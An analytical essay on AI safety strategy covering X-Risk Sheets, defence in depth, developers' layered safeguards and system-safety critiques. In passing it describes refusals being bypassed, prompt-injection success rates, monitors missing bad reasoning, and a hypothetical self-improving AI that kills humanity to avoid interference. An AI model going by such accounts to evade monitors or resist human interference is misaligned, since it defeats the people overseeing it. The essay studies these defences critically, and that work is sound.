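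Giving a safety team more money is one of the weakest changes on this ranking, although Hendrycks and Mazeika call the team's resources "a critical factor". Changing a company's goals ranks far higher, but few research papers could do that. The textbook gives no measurements to support the order, so the ranking is more useful for generating ideas than for settling such disagreements.

### Knowing which way to push

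The argument depends most on the claim that research can improve these factors. The examples of smoking and crowded rooms, even if accepted in full, show only that indirect research might reduce the risk. To justify a particular project, a researcher also needs to know whether it will improve or worsen a factor, and roughly by how much.

The theory of complex systems gives reasons to doubt this argument. *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, a later post by a researcher in whose lab Hendrycks did his PhD, credits him as an early proponent of the complex systems view and argues that straightforward attempts to control such systems have unintended consequences. If so, the complexity that makes indirect causes important also makes them hard to steer.

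Scholl (2022) warned in *Safetywashing* that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have an incentive to overstate how useful their work was for alignment. In a forum discussion in July 2022, one reader thought this was already happening. The reader had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and said people there often justified their work by its second-order benefits, such as building up the field or creating better norms. The reader considered these benefits real and important, but advised strong scepticism about projects whose first-order effects weren't promising.

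Woodside replied in July 2022 that second-order effects are often very large. His example was an unnamed billionaire who was funding AI safety research after starting a cryptocurrency exchange. The description fits Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt four months later and who was eventually convicted of fraud. The effects were large, but people who were counting on them at the time of Woodside's reply had badly misjudged them.

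Hendrycks and Mazeika do address one way safety research can backfire, by making AI more capable. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing images unlike their training data, so a researcher could report progress on anomaly detection after merely building a more accurate classifier. They want researchers to measure both abilities and show that safety has improved by more than the gain in accuracy predicts.

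Woodside and Hendrycks point out that the trend wouldn't be enough even if it continued, because a classifier with perfect accuracy would still score only about 88% at detecting anomalies, on a scale where random guessing scores 50%.

Researchers can sometimes divide a goal into parts and leave out the part that adds capability. Making a model more truthful, for example, might mean making it more accurate, better at judging its own uncertainty, or more honest. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard accuracy as a general capability and recommend that safety researchers work on the other two. This advice is useful, and a researcher can check the result. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose no comparable way to measure a paper's effect on incentives or leadership.

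### Long-term strategies

Hendrycks and Mazeika were worried about systems that didn't exist yet, so they looked for strategies that don't require a detailed picture of the future. They compare this to saving for retirement, which people can do sensibly without knowing what their old age will be like.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend building in safety early. The designers of many early internet protocols gave little thought to security, and the resulting problems persist. They also repeat the 2021 paper's claim that 75% of safety decisions come early in development. That figure comes from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* (1984), by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller. Leveson counts Miller among the founders of System Safety.

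The figure is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. It counts decisions and doesn't measure how much of the danger they determine. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the report it comes from as drawing on several technologies, but the report's title suggests that it is about aircraft, and an aircraft project has a recognisable early stage. They apply the figure to a whole research field, years before anyone builds the systems in question. Early decisions about one aircraft are little evidence of whether work on the image classifiers of 2022 would shape those systems.

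Woodside and Hendrycks have a better argument for starting early, which is that mistakes take time to find. Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for years before anyone found the flaw. Safety methods that researchers invent at the last minute won't have had years of scrutiny.

Another strategy is to make safety features more attractive to future developers. A company deciding which safety features to include will compare what each one adds to the product with what it takes away, and researchers can increase the benefits or reduce the drawbacks in advance.

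Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend preparing ideas for a crisis. They quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". For instance, if an AI accident alarmed governments, anomaly detection might by then be simple and reliable enough to include in regulation. This only helps if such an accident happens before a fatal one and leaves time to act.

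Since nobody knows which factors will matter most, Woodside and Hendrycks want the field to spread its effort over many of them, as an investor spreads money. They criticise AI safety researchers for having concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, while much of the progress in AI came from other methods. (AI companies have since returned to reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which if anything strengthens the case for hedging.)

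A commenter on the Alignment Forum thought the comparison with finance was mistaken, because investors accept lower average returns for less variation, while safety researchers should only care about making catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Whether researchers should spread out depends on how much each extra person adds. Suppose there are two independent approaches and only one needs to succeed. If each has a 20% chance of success with half the researchers and 30% with all of them, splitting up is better, since it gives a 36% chance overall. But if each has only a 5% chance with half the researchers, splitting up gives just under 10%, and they should all work on one approach. The commenter thought alignment might be like this, with research helping only once it is fully mature, but still leaned towards diversity because of what researchers would learn from it.

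### Filling in an X-Risk Sheet

To make researchers spell out such claims, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire about a paper's effect on existential risk. Of its fifteen questions, eight are about long-term effects on advanced AI, six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and one is for other comments. One question covers direct effects, meaning the hazards, vulnerabilities or failures that the work addresses, and another covers diffuse effects.

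Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in several sheets as examples, including one for a 2018 paper on adversarial training by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. A small change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, even if the image looks the same to a person. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small change that causes the largest error and adjusts the network to reduce that error. In symbols, it looks for

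min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change, ε is the largest change allowed, L measures the error, E is the average over images, and θ is the network's weights.

Under direct effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika list reduced vulnerability, proxy gaming, badly specified proxies, and AI "aggressively executing wrong routines". These entries rest on their idea of a measure of human values that is hard to manipulate, where the attacker is the AI pursuing the measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the limit on changes to an image may be irrelevant to human values, but think the method could still work if someone finds a suitable measure of distance.

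This isn't very direct, because someone would have to adapt a method for images to measures of human values, and a developer would then have to use it in a powerful system. Some of the sheet's diffuse effects affect safety more directly, including defence in depth, the cost of safety features, monitoring tools that are harder to fool, and safety culture.

The entry for safety culture says that the paper helps build the field by "creating a metric". In a chemical plant, safety culture includes things like whether a worker feels able to report a fault, but here it means that researchers have a number to improve. Woodside and Hendrycks write that many machine learning researchers in 2022 were dismissive of questions about alignment, and that the leading ones chose problems mainly because they found them interesting. They thought a well-defined problem with a score might attract researchers who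 had not been persuaded by warnings about extinction.

A metric could well change what a research field works on, but that is little evidence of whether a company will delay a product when its staff find a problem. Woodside and Hendrycks themselves mention that researchers who don't share the original motive may drift towards goals that no longer have much to do with existential risk. A metric attracts such researchers, and they may keep improving the score after it has stopped being useful.

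The sheet's treatment of cost is even more awkward. It lists safety feature costs among the factors that the work affects, but also reports that adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and much more expensive to train. For these reasons, most real-world image classifiers don't use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore tick the box for methods that trade off strongly against capabilities or economic value. According to their guide to the questions, a method that is highly sensitive to competition is probably not viable without firm regulation.

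In the section on capabilities, however, the loss of accuracy counts in the paper's favour, because it shows that the work doesn't make AI more capable. Ideally, a safety method would leave capabilities unchanged, so that it neither speeds up AI development nor discourages companies from using it. According to the paper, further research should reduce the loss, and the entry under diffuse effects may refer to this.

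Hendrycks and Mazeika admit in the sheet that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models. In another sheet, for a project on moral behaviour in text-based games, they disclose that the project's researchers sped up a widely used software library, which slightly helps capabilities research.

### Box-ticking

In the comments on Scholl's post, Hendrycks offered the sheets as a remedy for safetywashing and said that his group now included them in its papers. The user Bird Concept compared them to the safety questionnaires for undergraduate psychology experiments, saying that most students did what they had already planned, then hurriedly adjusted their answers before the deadline. Bird Concept expected the sheets to increase safetywashing, because they would pressure researchers with nothing to say about safety to claim that their work helped.

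The reader's example was a sheet from Hendrycks's own group, for a paper on using AI to forecast events. The sheet argued that better forecasts could improve political leaders' decisions and so help humanity cope with the upheaval that AI may cause. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions on AI, and stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment. The reader argued that almost any AI paper could claim to reduce existential risk with reasoning that abstract.

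Woodside agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought conversations and blog posts were easier to exploit because people can tailor their claims to the audience. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could have told funders that their work helped with safety, and Bird Concept would have had nothing in writing to criticise. Woodside would worry if every conference required sheets, but not if they were required only for papers presented as AI safety work or used to seek safety funding.

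Woodside is right that a written claim is easier to criticise, but researchers can easily fill in the form with claims that nobody can refute. They list the diffuse factors a paper affects, but don't have to say how much or in which direction. The guide only suggests that they might say what would change their minds. Woodside hoped that funders and reviewers would challenge the answers. Without that scrutiny, a vague account of diffuse effects would be accepted as easily as a good one.

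## The case for layered defences and safe design principles

Safety measures that stand directly between a hazard and its victims are easier to test than diffuse effects, but in AI none of them is reliable. A developer can use several at once, an approach safety engineers call defence in depth. The term comes from military strategy, where a commander who expects the enemy to break through the front line keeps other lines behind it. At a nuclear power station, radioactive material has to get through the metal tubes that hold the fuel, then the steel reactor vessel, then the containment building before it can hurt anyone outside.

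AI developers can combine many imperfect safety methods. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding new ways to get around the refusals. Software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions sometimes misses them. Researchers have tried to delete dangerous knowledge from trained models, but it can often be recovered. If several methods each work most of the time and fail on different occasions, the combination can work almost all of the time.

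Layering also lets people cooperate when they disagree about the danger. One researcher may expect catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals, while another may expect it from terrorists using an AI that obeys them. Each can add a defence without first convincing the other.

### Slices of cheese

The psychologist James Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most hazards but has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In his model, the holes open, close and move. Some are mistakes by the people doing the work, while others result from decisions that designers or managers made years earlier. At Bhopal, the missing disc and the disused refrigeration were holes in different slices.

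Hendrycks turns this picture into arithmetic in his textbook's chapter on *Safety Engineering*. He thinks it is often reasonable to assume that a new layer removes about 90% of the risk that the earlier layers left. His example has three layers:

1. Extra training teaches the model to reject harmful requests, which works for 90% of them.
2. An "artificial conscience" discourages the model from pursuing its objective at the expense of human wellbeing, but fails 10% of the time.
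3. AI "watchdogs" monitor the model after release and catch nine out of ten harmful actions.

The share of dangerous events that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three layers of defence each stop 90% of the dangerous events that reach them, then out of 10,000 events the first layer lets through 1,000, the second 100 and the third 10. Together they are 99.9% reliable, or "three nines", with each layer adding one nine. To do as well with only one of these layers, a developer would have to make it fail a hundred times less often. Improvements usually get harder as a method approaches perfection, so three mediocre defences may be much cheaper than one excellent one.

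Hendrycks gives no measurements to support the 90% figure, and the multiplication is invalid if the layers share weaknesses. But three layers that always failed together would still protect as well as one, as long as they didn't interfere with each other or make people careless. A developer who wrongly assumes the layers are independent therefore wastes effort and is overconfident, but hasn't made the model itself more dangerous.

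Another problem with the example is that its layers guard against different hazards. Training a model to reject harmful requests does not stop it from harming people unprompted in pursuit of its own objective. Only the conscience and the watchdogs guard against this, so 100 of the 10,000 events get through instead of 10. Anyone who adds up nines has to do so separately for each hazard, counting only the layers that guard against it.

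Hendrycks's other example, the unexpected abilities that sometimes appear in larger models, does this better. He suggests four defences against dangerous ones. Developers could increase computing power threefold between training runs instead of tenfold, test each model for hazardous abilities, release it to a few users at a time, and watch for anomalies afterwards. All four address the same hazard at different stages. The smaller increases give testers more chances to notice a new ability before the next increase, since a hundredfold increase in computing power takes five threefold steps but only two tenfold ones.

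### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the idea to humanity as a whole in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They asked why so few of the many things that harm people could kill everyone, and answered that a danger has to get through three layers of defence to do so.

Prevention stops catastrophes from starting. People tend to notice and discourage harmful activities, so a danger must be natural, hard to foresee, caused deliberately, or caused by people who can't coordinate to avoid it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend fail-safe designs, compulsory insurance and learning from high reliability organisations to prevent accidents, and international cooperation for shared problems such as global warming.

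Response means stopping a catastrophe from becoming global. Unlike a large asteroid impact, an epidemic grows in many small steps, which gives people time to contain it. They do best if they act early.

Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. People live all over the planet, and some spend months out of contact or have years of stored food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a proposal for permanently staffed underground refuges. They also mention an argument that these would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some protection.

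They express the probability of extinction from a given danger as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery.

Planners should therefore compare relative improvements, not absolute ones. Suppose a danger has c at 20%, g at 50% and e at 10%, so the risk of extinction is 1%. Shelters that reduce e from 10% to 5% halve that risk. Preventive work that cuts c by the same five percentage points, to 15%, lowers the risk only to 0.75%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with the money available.

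This usually rules out a probability close to 100%. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, and there may be no practical way to change that. Money should go towards finding and deflecting asteroids, and towards securing food for the survivors.

When every layer has a reasonable chance of working, the best plan is usually to strengthen all three, because the cheapest improvements to each layer run out. If the first halving of any layer's failure rate costs £1 million and the second costs £2 million, a planner who spends £3 million on prevention alone gets two halvings, which cut the risk to a quarter. Spending £1 million on each layer instead gets three halvings, which cut the risk to an eighth. A planner with only £1 million would gain nothing by splitting it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accordingly say that defence in depth tends to be best only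 when the budget is fairly large.

In one of their examples, a machine learning system unexpectedly improves itself very quickly, then kills humanity so that nobody can interfere with its objectives. They suggest that the danger would probably grow in one large jump, leaving few chances to respond. At the end, the system would be deliberately trying to reach everybody and could anticipate the survivors' plans.

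In that case both g and e may be close to 100%, so p is almost equal to c. Under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule, nearly all the money should then go to prevention, though they don't draw this conclusion. It depends on how sudden the jump is. If an AI gains power in many smaller steps, people may have time to respond. If it doesn't, the case for defence in depth against it has to rest on building several layers within prevention.

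Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between layers, though they give an example. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic would help contain it but might delay research on a treatment. Their paper does discuss conditions that weaken several layers at once, such as a regional war that makes countries less willing to cooperate. Hendrycks and Mazeika would call these diffuse factors.

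Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' historical example is the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway at Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and the diverted planes caused so much congestion that aircraft had to taxi along the runway others used for take-off, which removed a defence against collisions. The researchers don't know whether extra money would do more good against particular dangers or against underlying conditions that weaken defences, as the congestion did.

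### The bow tie

Engineers make a similar division for individual accidents with a bow tie diagram. They put the accident at the knot, the measures that might prevent it on the left, and those that would limit the damage on the right. If the accident is a rock climber's fall, chalk on the hands goes on the left and a cushioned floor on the right.

In Hendrycks's example, the event at the knot is an AI gaming its proxy goal. Limits on the AI's power are on the left and anomaly detection is on the right. Both are among the remedies he listed under the risk equation.

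The side of the diagram on which a measure belongs depends on the event chosen as the knot. If the knot is a catastrophe that the gaming might lead to, anomaly detection moves to the left side as a preventive measure. If the knot is human extinction, the right side is empty. The diagram is therefore useful for existential risk only if the analyst chooses an earlier event that people could survive and recover from.

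Hendrycks considers prevention generally more efficient than protection, but uses the *Titanic* to show why designers need both. They had divided the hull into watertight compartments, and many people believed that this made the ship unsinkable. It carried too few lifeboats for everyone aboard, partly because people expected lifeboats to ferry passengers to another ship and not to hold them all at once. (He also says that safety engineers now largely regard the bow tie and the Swiss cheese model as outdated.)

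### Eight principles of safe design

Hendrycks lists eight principles that engineers use to design layers of defence. The principles apply to the AI system and to its surroundings, such as the security system that controls who can use it.

| Principle | Ordinary example | Proposed use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A handbrake that can slow the car if the foot brake fails | A "moral parliament", where simulated advocates of different moral theories negotiate and vote on what the AI should do |
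| Separation of duties | Two people who each look after one of two chemicals that explode when mixed | Several specialised AI systems instead of one general system |
| Least privilege | Locks on the chemical cupboards | No internet connection or administrator access unless the task requires it |
| Fail-safes | Lift brakes that clamp shut when the cable loses tension | A system that stops when its confidence is too low or the likely harm too high; a kill switch |
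| Antifragility | Bones that get denser under load | An AI that keeps learning from its mistakes after release |
| Negative feedback | Sweating, which cools an overheated body | Monitors that notice an AI gaining power, then disconnect it, reset it or use other AIs to disempower it |
| Transparency | A pilot who knows how to override the autopilot | Research into how models reach their decisions |
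| Defence in depth | Masks, distancing and hand-washing against a virus | Several of these measures together |

Hendrycks warns that some of the safe design principles can be useless or harmful in certain systems. His main example concerns antifragility, the ability to become stronger through setbacks. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to improve by learning from its conversations. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist remarks, some of them apparently not copied from users, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. An AI that learns after release can correct its mistakes, but it can also learn things its designers never wanted, and tests done before release no longer describe the system in use.

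Developers can avoid some of this danger by learning from deployment themselves, so that the released model doesn't have to change by itself. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out a policy of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a model, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. But the policy relies on capabilities growing gradually enough for one model to be a useful guide to its successor, and on early mistakes being survivable.

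Defence in depth also has a drawback, because each layer makes the system more complicated and layers can interfere with one another, as Maas warned in 2018. Hendrycks gives the example of a person who avoids others to escape infection, but whose immune system weakens from lack of contact with germs.

Hendrycks gives no comparable warnings about some of the other proposals, though they need them. A handbrake provides redundancy because it does the same job as the foot brake. Moral theories differ on what the job is, so a parliament of them is closer to a way of reaching compromises. It may still prevent extreme decisions, as Hendrycks intends, but it doesn't provide a backup if one theory fails.

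The proposed fail-safes also depend on a signal that something is wrong, whereas the lift brake needs no signal because only the tension in the cable holds it open. A kill switch works only if somebody notices the problem and can still reach the switch. A confidence monitor does nothing if the AI assigns high confidence to a wrong conclusion, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing that had not happened. To copy the lift brake, engineers would have to build an AI that stopped unless it kept receiving permission to continue. Even then, stopping would have to be safe, unlike in the case of the lander, which crashed because its engines stopped.

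Least privilege is probably the most useful principle on the list. Developers can apply it without knowing an AI's goals, and can check that they have done so. A system with no internet access can't easily copy itself to another company's server, whatever its goals. But restricting access also makes a system less useful, since an assistant that books flights needs to use websites and spend money. Commercial pressure works against separation of duties for similar reasons, and developers have mostly built general-purpose models instead of collections of specialised ones.

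### What the developers count as layers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is training the model to have the right goals. People may not be able to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so Shah and colleagues propose using AI to help them. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

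The second line of defence assumes that the first has failed. Shah and colleagues would treat the model like an employee whom the company doesn't trust, restricting its access and recording what it does. They expect AI systems to do narrower jobs than human employees, so the company could restrict them more precisely. These restrictions apply the principle of least privilege to a possibly hostile AI. A monitor that is cheap to run would check everything the model does and pass suspicious cases to a more capable and expensive one. These measures form a true second layer because they are meant to work even when the model's goals are bad.

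Shah and colleagues add more layers of defence against people who want to misuse a model. They would train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, give only vetted users access to dangerous capabilities, and protect the model from theft. They would also use AI to strengthen defences outside the company, for instance by quickly repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure.

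OpenAI says it took its layered approach from fields such as aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. For some layers, it trains models to follow safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist manipulation. Other layers are outside the model, including monitoring after release, information security and the study of publicly available intelligence. OpenAI says it layers these defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur".

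Not every layer of defence protects against every hazard, so a system with seven layers may have only two or three against any particular one. A thief who steals a model from OpenAI has to defeat the company's information security, but can then retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Good security against thieves does little to stop a model from deceiving its legitimate users.

OpenAI also presented safety as five layers in a livestream in October 2025. According to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, a forum post about the event, the layers ran from the most internal to the most external: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. OpenAI called value alignment the most important long-term question for superintelligence. These layers are more like research areas than barriers, and three of them resemble the areas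 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) organises its protections by threat. Where a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, the protections include automated filters with exemptions only for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security against theft. For AI systems that might sabotage the company that uses them, Anthropic recommends some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether the AI could carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. The policy has the structure of defence in depth, although the table that sets out these protections doesn't use the phrase.

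International advisers also endorse layered defences. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment for policymakers that Yoshua Bengio chairs, says that developers are combining safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The full 2026 edition includes a Swiss cheese diagram and also counts organisational and societal measures as layers, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack, which could work even if an AI had already provided the instructions. But it cautions that layering mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks.

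The societal layers cover response and resilience, which developers mostly leave to others. Against an AI-assisted biological attack, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracing contacts, and stockpiling vaccines. There is little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against dangers from AI, and governments have spent little on them. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, has offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. If the cheapest improvements are still available, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument is a reason to spend more, at least on defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks.

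### No combined number

Neither the three companies nor the international experts give a number for the combined protection when they describe these layers. Part of the difficulty, according to Shah and colleagues, is that testers can measure how hard it is to get a dangerous capability out of a model, but more research is needed to relate that to the overall risk. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Most developers' safety frameworks set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules for aviation and nuclear power.

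Figures exist for some individual hazards, such as prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. Developers' own tests of major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 show that these attacks became less successful but still worked relatively often. The tests allowed ten attempts, which matters because a layer that stops 90% of attempts may stop far fewer than 90% of attackers. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Hendrycks's three nines therefore illustrate how layers combine and are not an estimate of what anyone has achieved.

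A low failure rate at one company wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker has to get past all the layers at one company but can choose which company to attack. If nine developers each stop 99.9% of attacks and a tenth stops only 90%, a terrorist who targets the tenth succeeds one time in ten, however careful the others are. Shah and colleagues accept this, and consider governance at least as important as their technical measures.

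Anthropic has changed its policy for a related reason. It previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument may be correct, but the change makes one company's layers of defence depend partly on its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

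## The system safety scholars' objection: safety belongs to the whole system

Most of the layers that AI developers describe are either part of a model, like refusal training, or software around it, like filters and monitors. Scholars in Leveson's tradition object that a model can't be safe by itself, because whether anyone gets hurt also depends on the people who use it, the organisation that runs it and the rules they both follow. These scholars mostly accept the borrowed concepts, many of which came from their own field, but think AI researchers should apply them to the whole system, not just the model and the software around it.

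### Drawing the boundary

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. One of his examples is a model that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust the model until its predictions pass a test for bias. But if the officers who use it already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and the bias will return when engineers retrain the model on the arrest records. Adjusting the model cannot remove this source of bias, because it lies in how the police patrol.

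Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, wants the analyst to draw the system's boundary around the police and their records as well as the model. The analyst can then look for hazards in Leveson's sense, which are states the system should never be in, and write constraints to keep it out of them. Some constraints will apply to the software, and others to officers, managers or regulators.

Dobbe uses four conditions for control to find out which constraints are missing. A controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an accurate model of the process it controls. He applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an automated risk classification and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and lost their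 homes. On Dobbe's analysis, the system relied on illegitimate information, had no safeguards, and did not account for how an accusation would affect a family. An analyst who had listed false accusations as a hazard would have had to provide a proper way to appeal.

That is easier to see in hindsight, and a more accurate classifier would also have spared some of the families. But even a very accurate one would have wrongly flagged at least one family, which would still have needed the appeal.

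### Reliability mistaken for safety

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the first *International AI Safety Report*, written with contributions from 96 experts. Dobbe's main objection is that the experts measured the reliability of models and called it safety. The report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Testers can measure how often a model produces such outputs without knowing where people will use it, and Dobbe takes this as a sign that they are measuring something other than safety.

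Like Leveson, he argues that a system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable. A face recognition system that never makes a mistake is more dangerous than a poor one if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, but aviation uses them safely because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers may make it more reliable, but on this view they can't claim to have made it safe.

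Hendrycks and Mazeika's "nines of reliability" may be an example of the same confusion, depending on what counts as a success. If a success is a model refusing a harmful request, Dobbe's objection applies in full. It doesn't apply if a success is a century without an existential catastrophe, because the nines then describe the whole world, though Dobbe would doubt that anyone could estimate the number. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same unit for both, so a reader can easily mistake nines that measure a model's refusals for nines that measure the world's safety.

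Dobbe goes too far when he writes that nobody can make any claim about safety without knowing the context. A secure laboratory might have a use for instructions for making a pandemic virus, but there is no safe way to give them to the general public. A developer who stops a public model from producing them removes that hazard from every product built on the model. This objection doesn't affect Dobbe's more modest claim that a well-behaved model isn't enough to make a system safe.

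### The curse of flexibility

Software has no physical limit like the weight a bridge's materials can carry, so engineers can always add another function, and when something goes wrong they can add a patch instead of reconsidering the design. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. Software is limited by how much complexity people can understand, and engineers can exceed that limit without noticing.

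According to Leveson, nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the twenty years before her book came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. In the worst cases, nobody has worked out what a program is for or which actions it must never take. The Mars Polar Lander's programmers, for example, met a specification that left out a crucial requirement.

Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. A company trains a general-purpose model before anyone knows all its uses, so nobody can write a complete list of what it must not do. Other companies then build products on it, which further separates the model's developers from the doctors or engineers who understand the work it is used for. The developers can't explain how the model reaches its answers, and they patch problems with filters and further training without revisiting the design.

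He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that for many safety-critical jobs people should build simpler models or use something else. Hendrycks's principle of separation of duties also favours several specialised systems over a general one. This advice is practical for a hospital choosing software, but it is less useful against the dangers that existential risk researchers worry about, because a general-purpose model could do great harm from a setting nobody had classed as safety-critical, such as an office where it writes code.

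### What the international report left out

The *International AI Safety Report* introduces system safety at the start of its section on managing risk, as an approach that combines engineering and management to control hazards throughout a system's life and that considers organisational structures and human factors. But Dobbe points out that it is missing from the executive summary and the recommendations. The rest of the section is mainly about technical methods, and the experts conclude that even the best of these have serious limitations. Dobbe finds this unsurprising, because tests of a model were never meant to capture the circumstances of its use.

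Dobbe traces the problem to the report's definitions. Its glossary describes a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the user. Anyone who starts from that definition will tend to overlook remedies such as staff training, working procedures or a ban on certain uses. Dobbe also asks who chose the risks in the report and how, since it doesn't explain whether the list is complete. This matters because the list of losses determines the rest of a system safety analysis.

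The criticism is fair within limits, though Dobbe acknowledges that the experts discussed competitive pressure and how little governments know about companies' models. The 2026 edition went further by counting organisational and societal measures as layers of defence. That would probably satisfy him only partly, because he wants analysts to study how the technical and social parts affect each other, and listing social layers beside technical ones still treats them separately.

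### Concrete problems in real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the older vocabulary of AI safety on real cases. They took three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), found an example of each, and examined what had gone wrong.

One of the problems is safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trying things without doing damage. Raji and Dobbe give two fatal crashes as examples. In one, in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. This resembles the technical problem of "absent supervision", in which a system has to behave well when nobody is watching. But Uber's managers had a way to check on its drivers and rarely used it.

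In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its software had failed to recognise. The driver could have braked at any time, so the car had what AI researchers call safe interruptibility. But the car also let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and this one didn't brake in time. In both crashes, a safety feature was available but people didn't use it.

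The 2016 paper defines an accident as a harmful and unexpected result of a system designed for some task. Raji and Dobbe object that these crashes weren't unexpected. The companies were testing unfinished products on public roads and knew the software would make mistakes, so the important question was what they had done to prepare.

They overstate their evidence when they write that the National Transportation Safety Board declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the Tempe crash. Dobbe's 2022 chapter reports the finding more accurately. The board named the driver's conduct as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all consequences of its safety culture.

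Another of the problems is scalable oversight, which arises when checking a system's work properly takes too many resources to do often. IBM's Watson was supposed to advise on cancer treatment at a Houston hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented IBM from using patient records, so the company trained Watson on official guidelines and journal articles instead. When a promising drug appeared for tumours with a particular mutation, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines based on a trial of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Watson's recommendations didn't change, because four cases were too few to affect its predictions. The hospital dropped the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

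### Six unlearned lessons

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from single accidents to the whole industry. Its title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on car makers, and to AUC, a common measure of how well a model classifies. The paper lists six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn from disasters, and finds signs of each failure in AI companies.

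| Unlearned lesson | Example from a disaster | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | NASA launched the shuttle *Challenger* in weather colder than its rockets were designed for | Companies treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX under business pressure | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut safety work from the submarine *Scorpion*'s overhaul and later lost it | Companies ship test versions that others come to depend on |
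| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying result | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components in an unsafe system | Chernobyl's operators ran the reactor in ways its designers hadn't intended | Companies rely on filters and on certifying the model |
| Passing responsibility down | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after the Uber crash | The "human in the loop" takes the blame |

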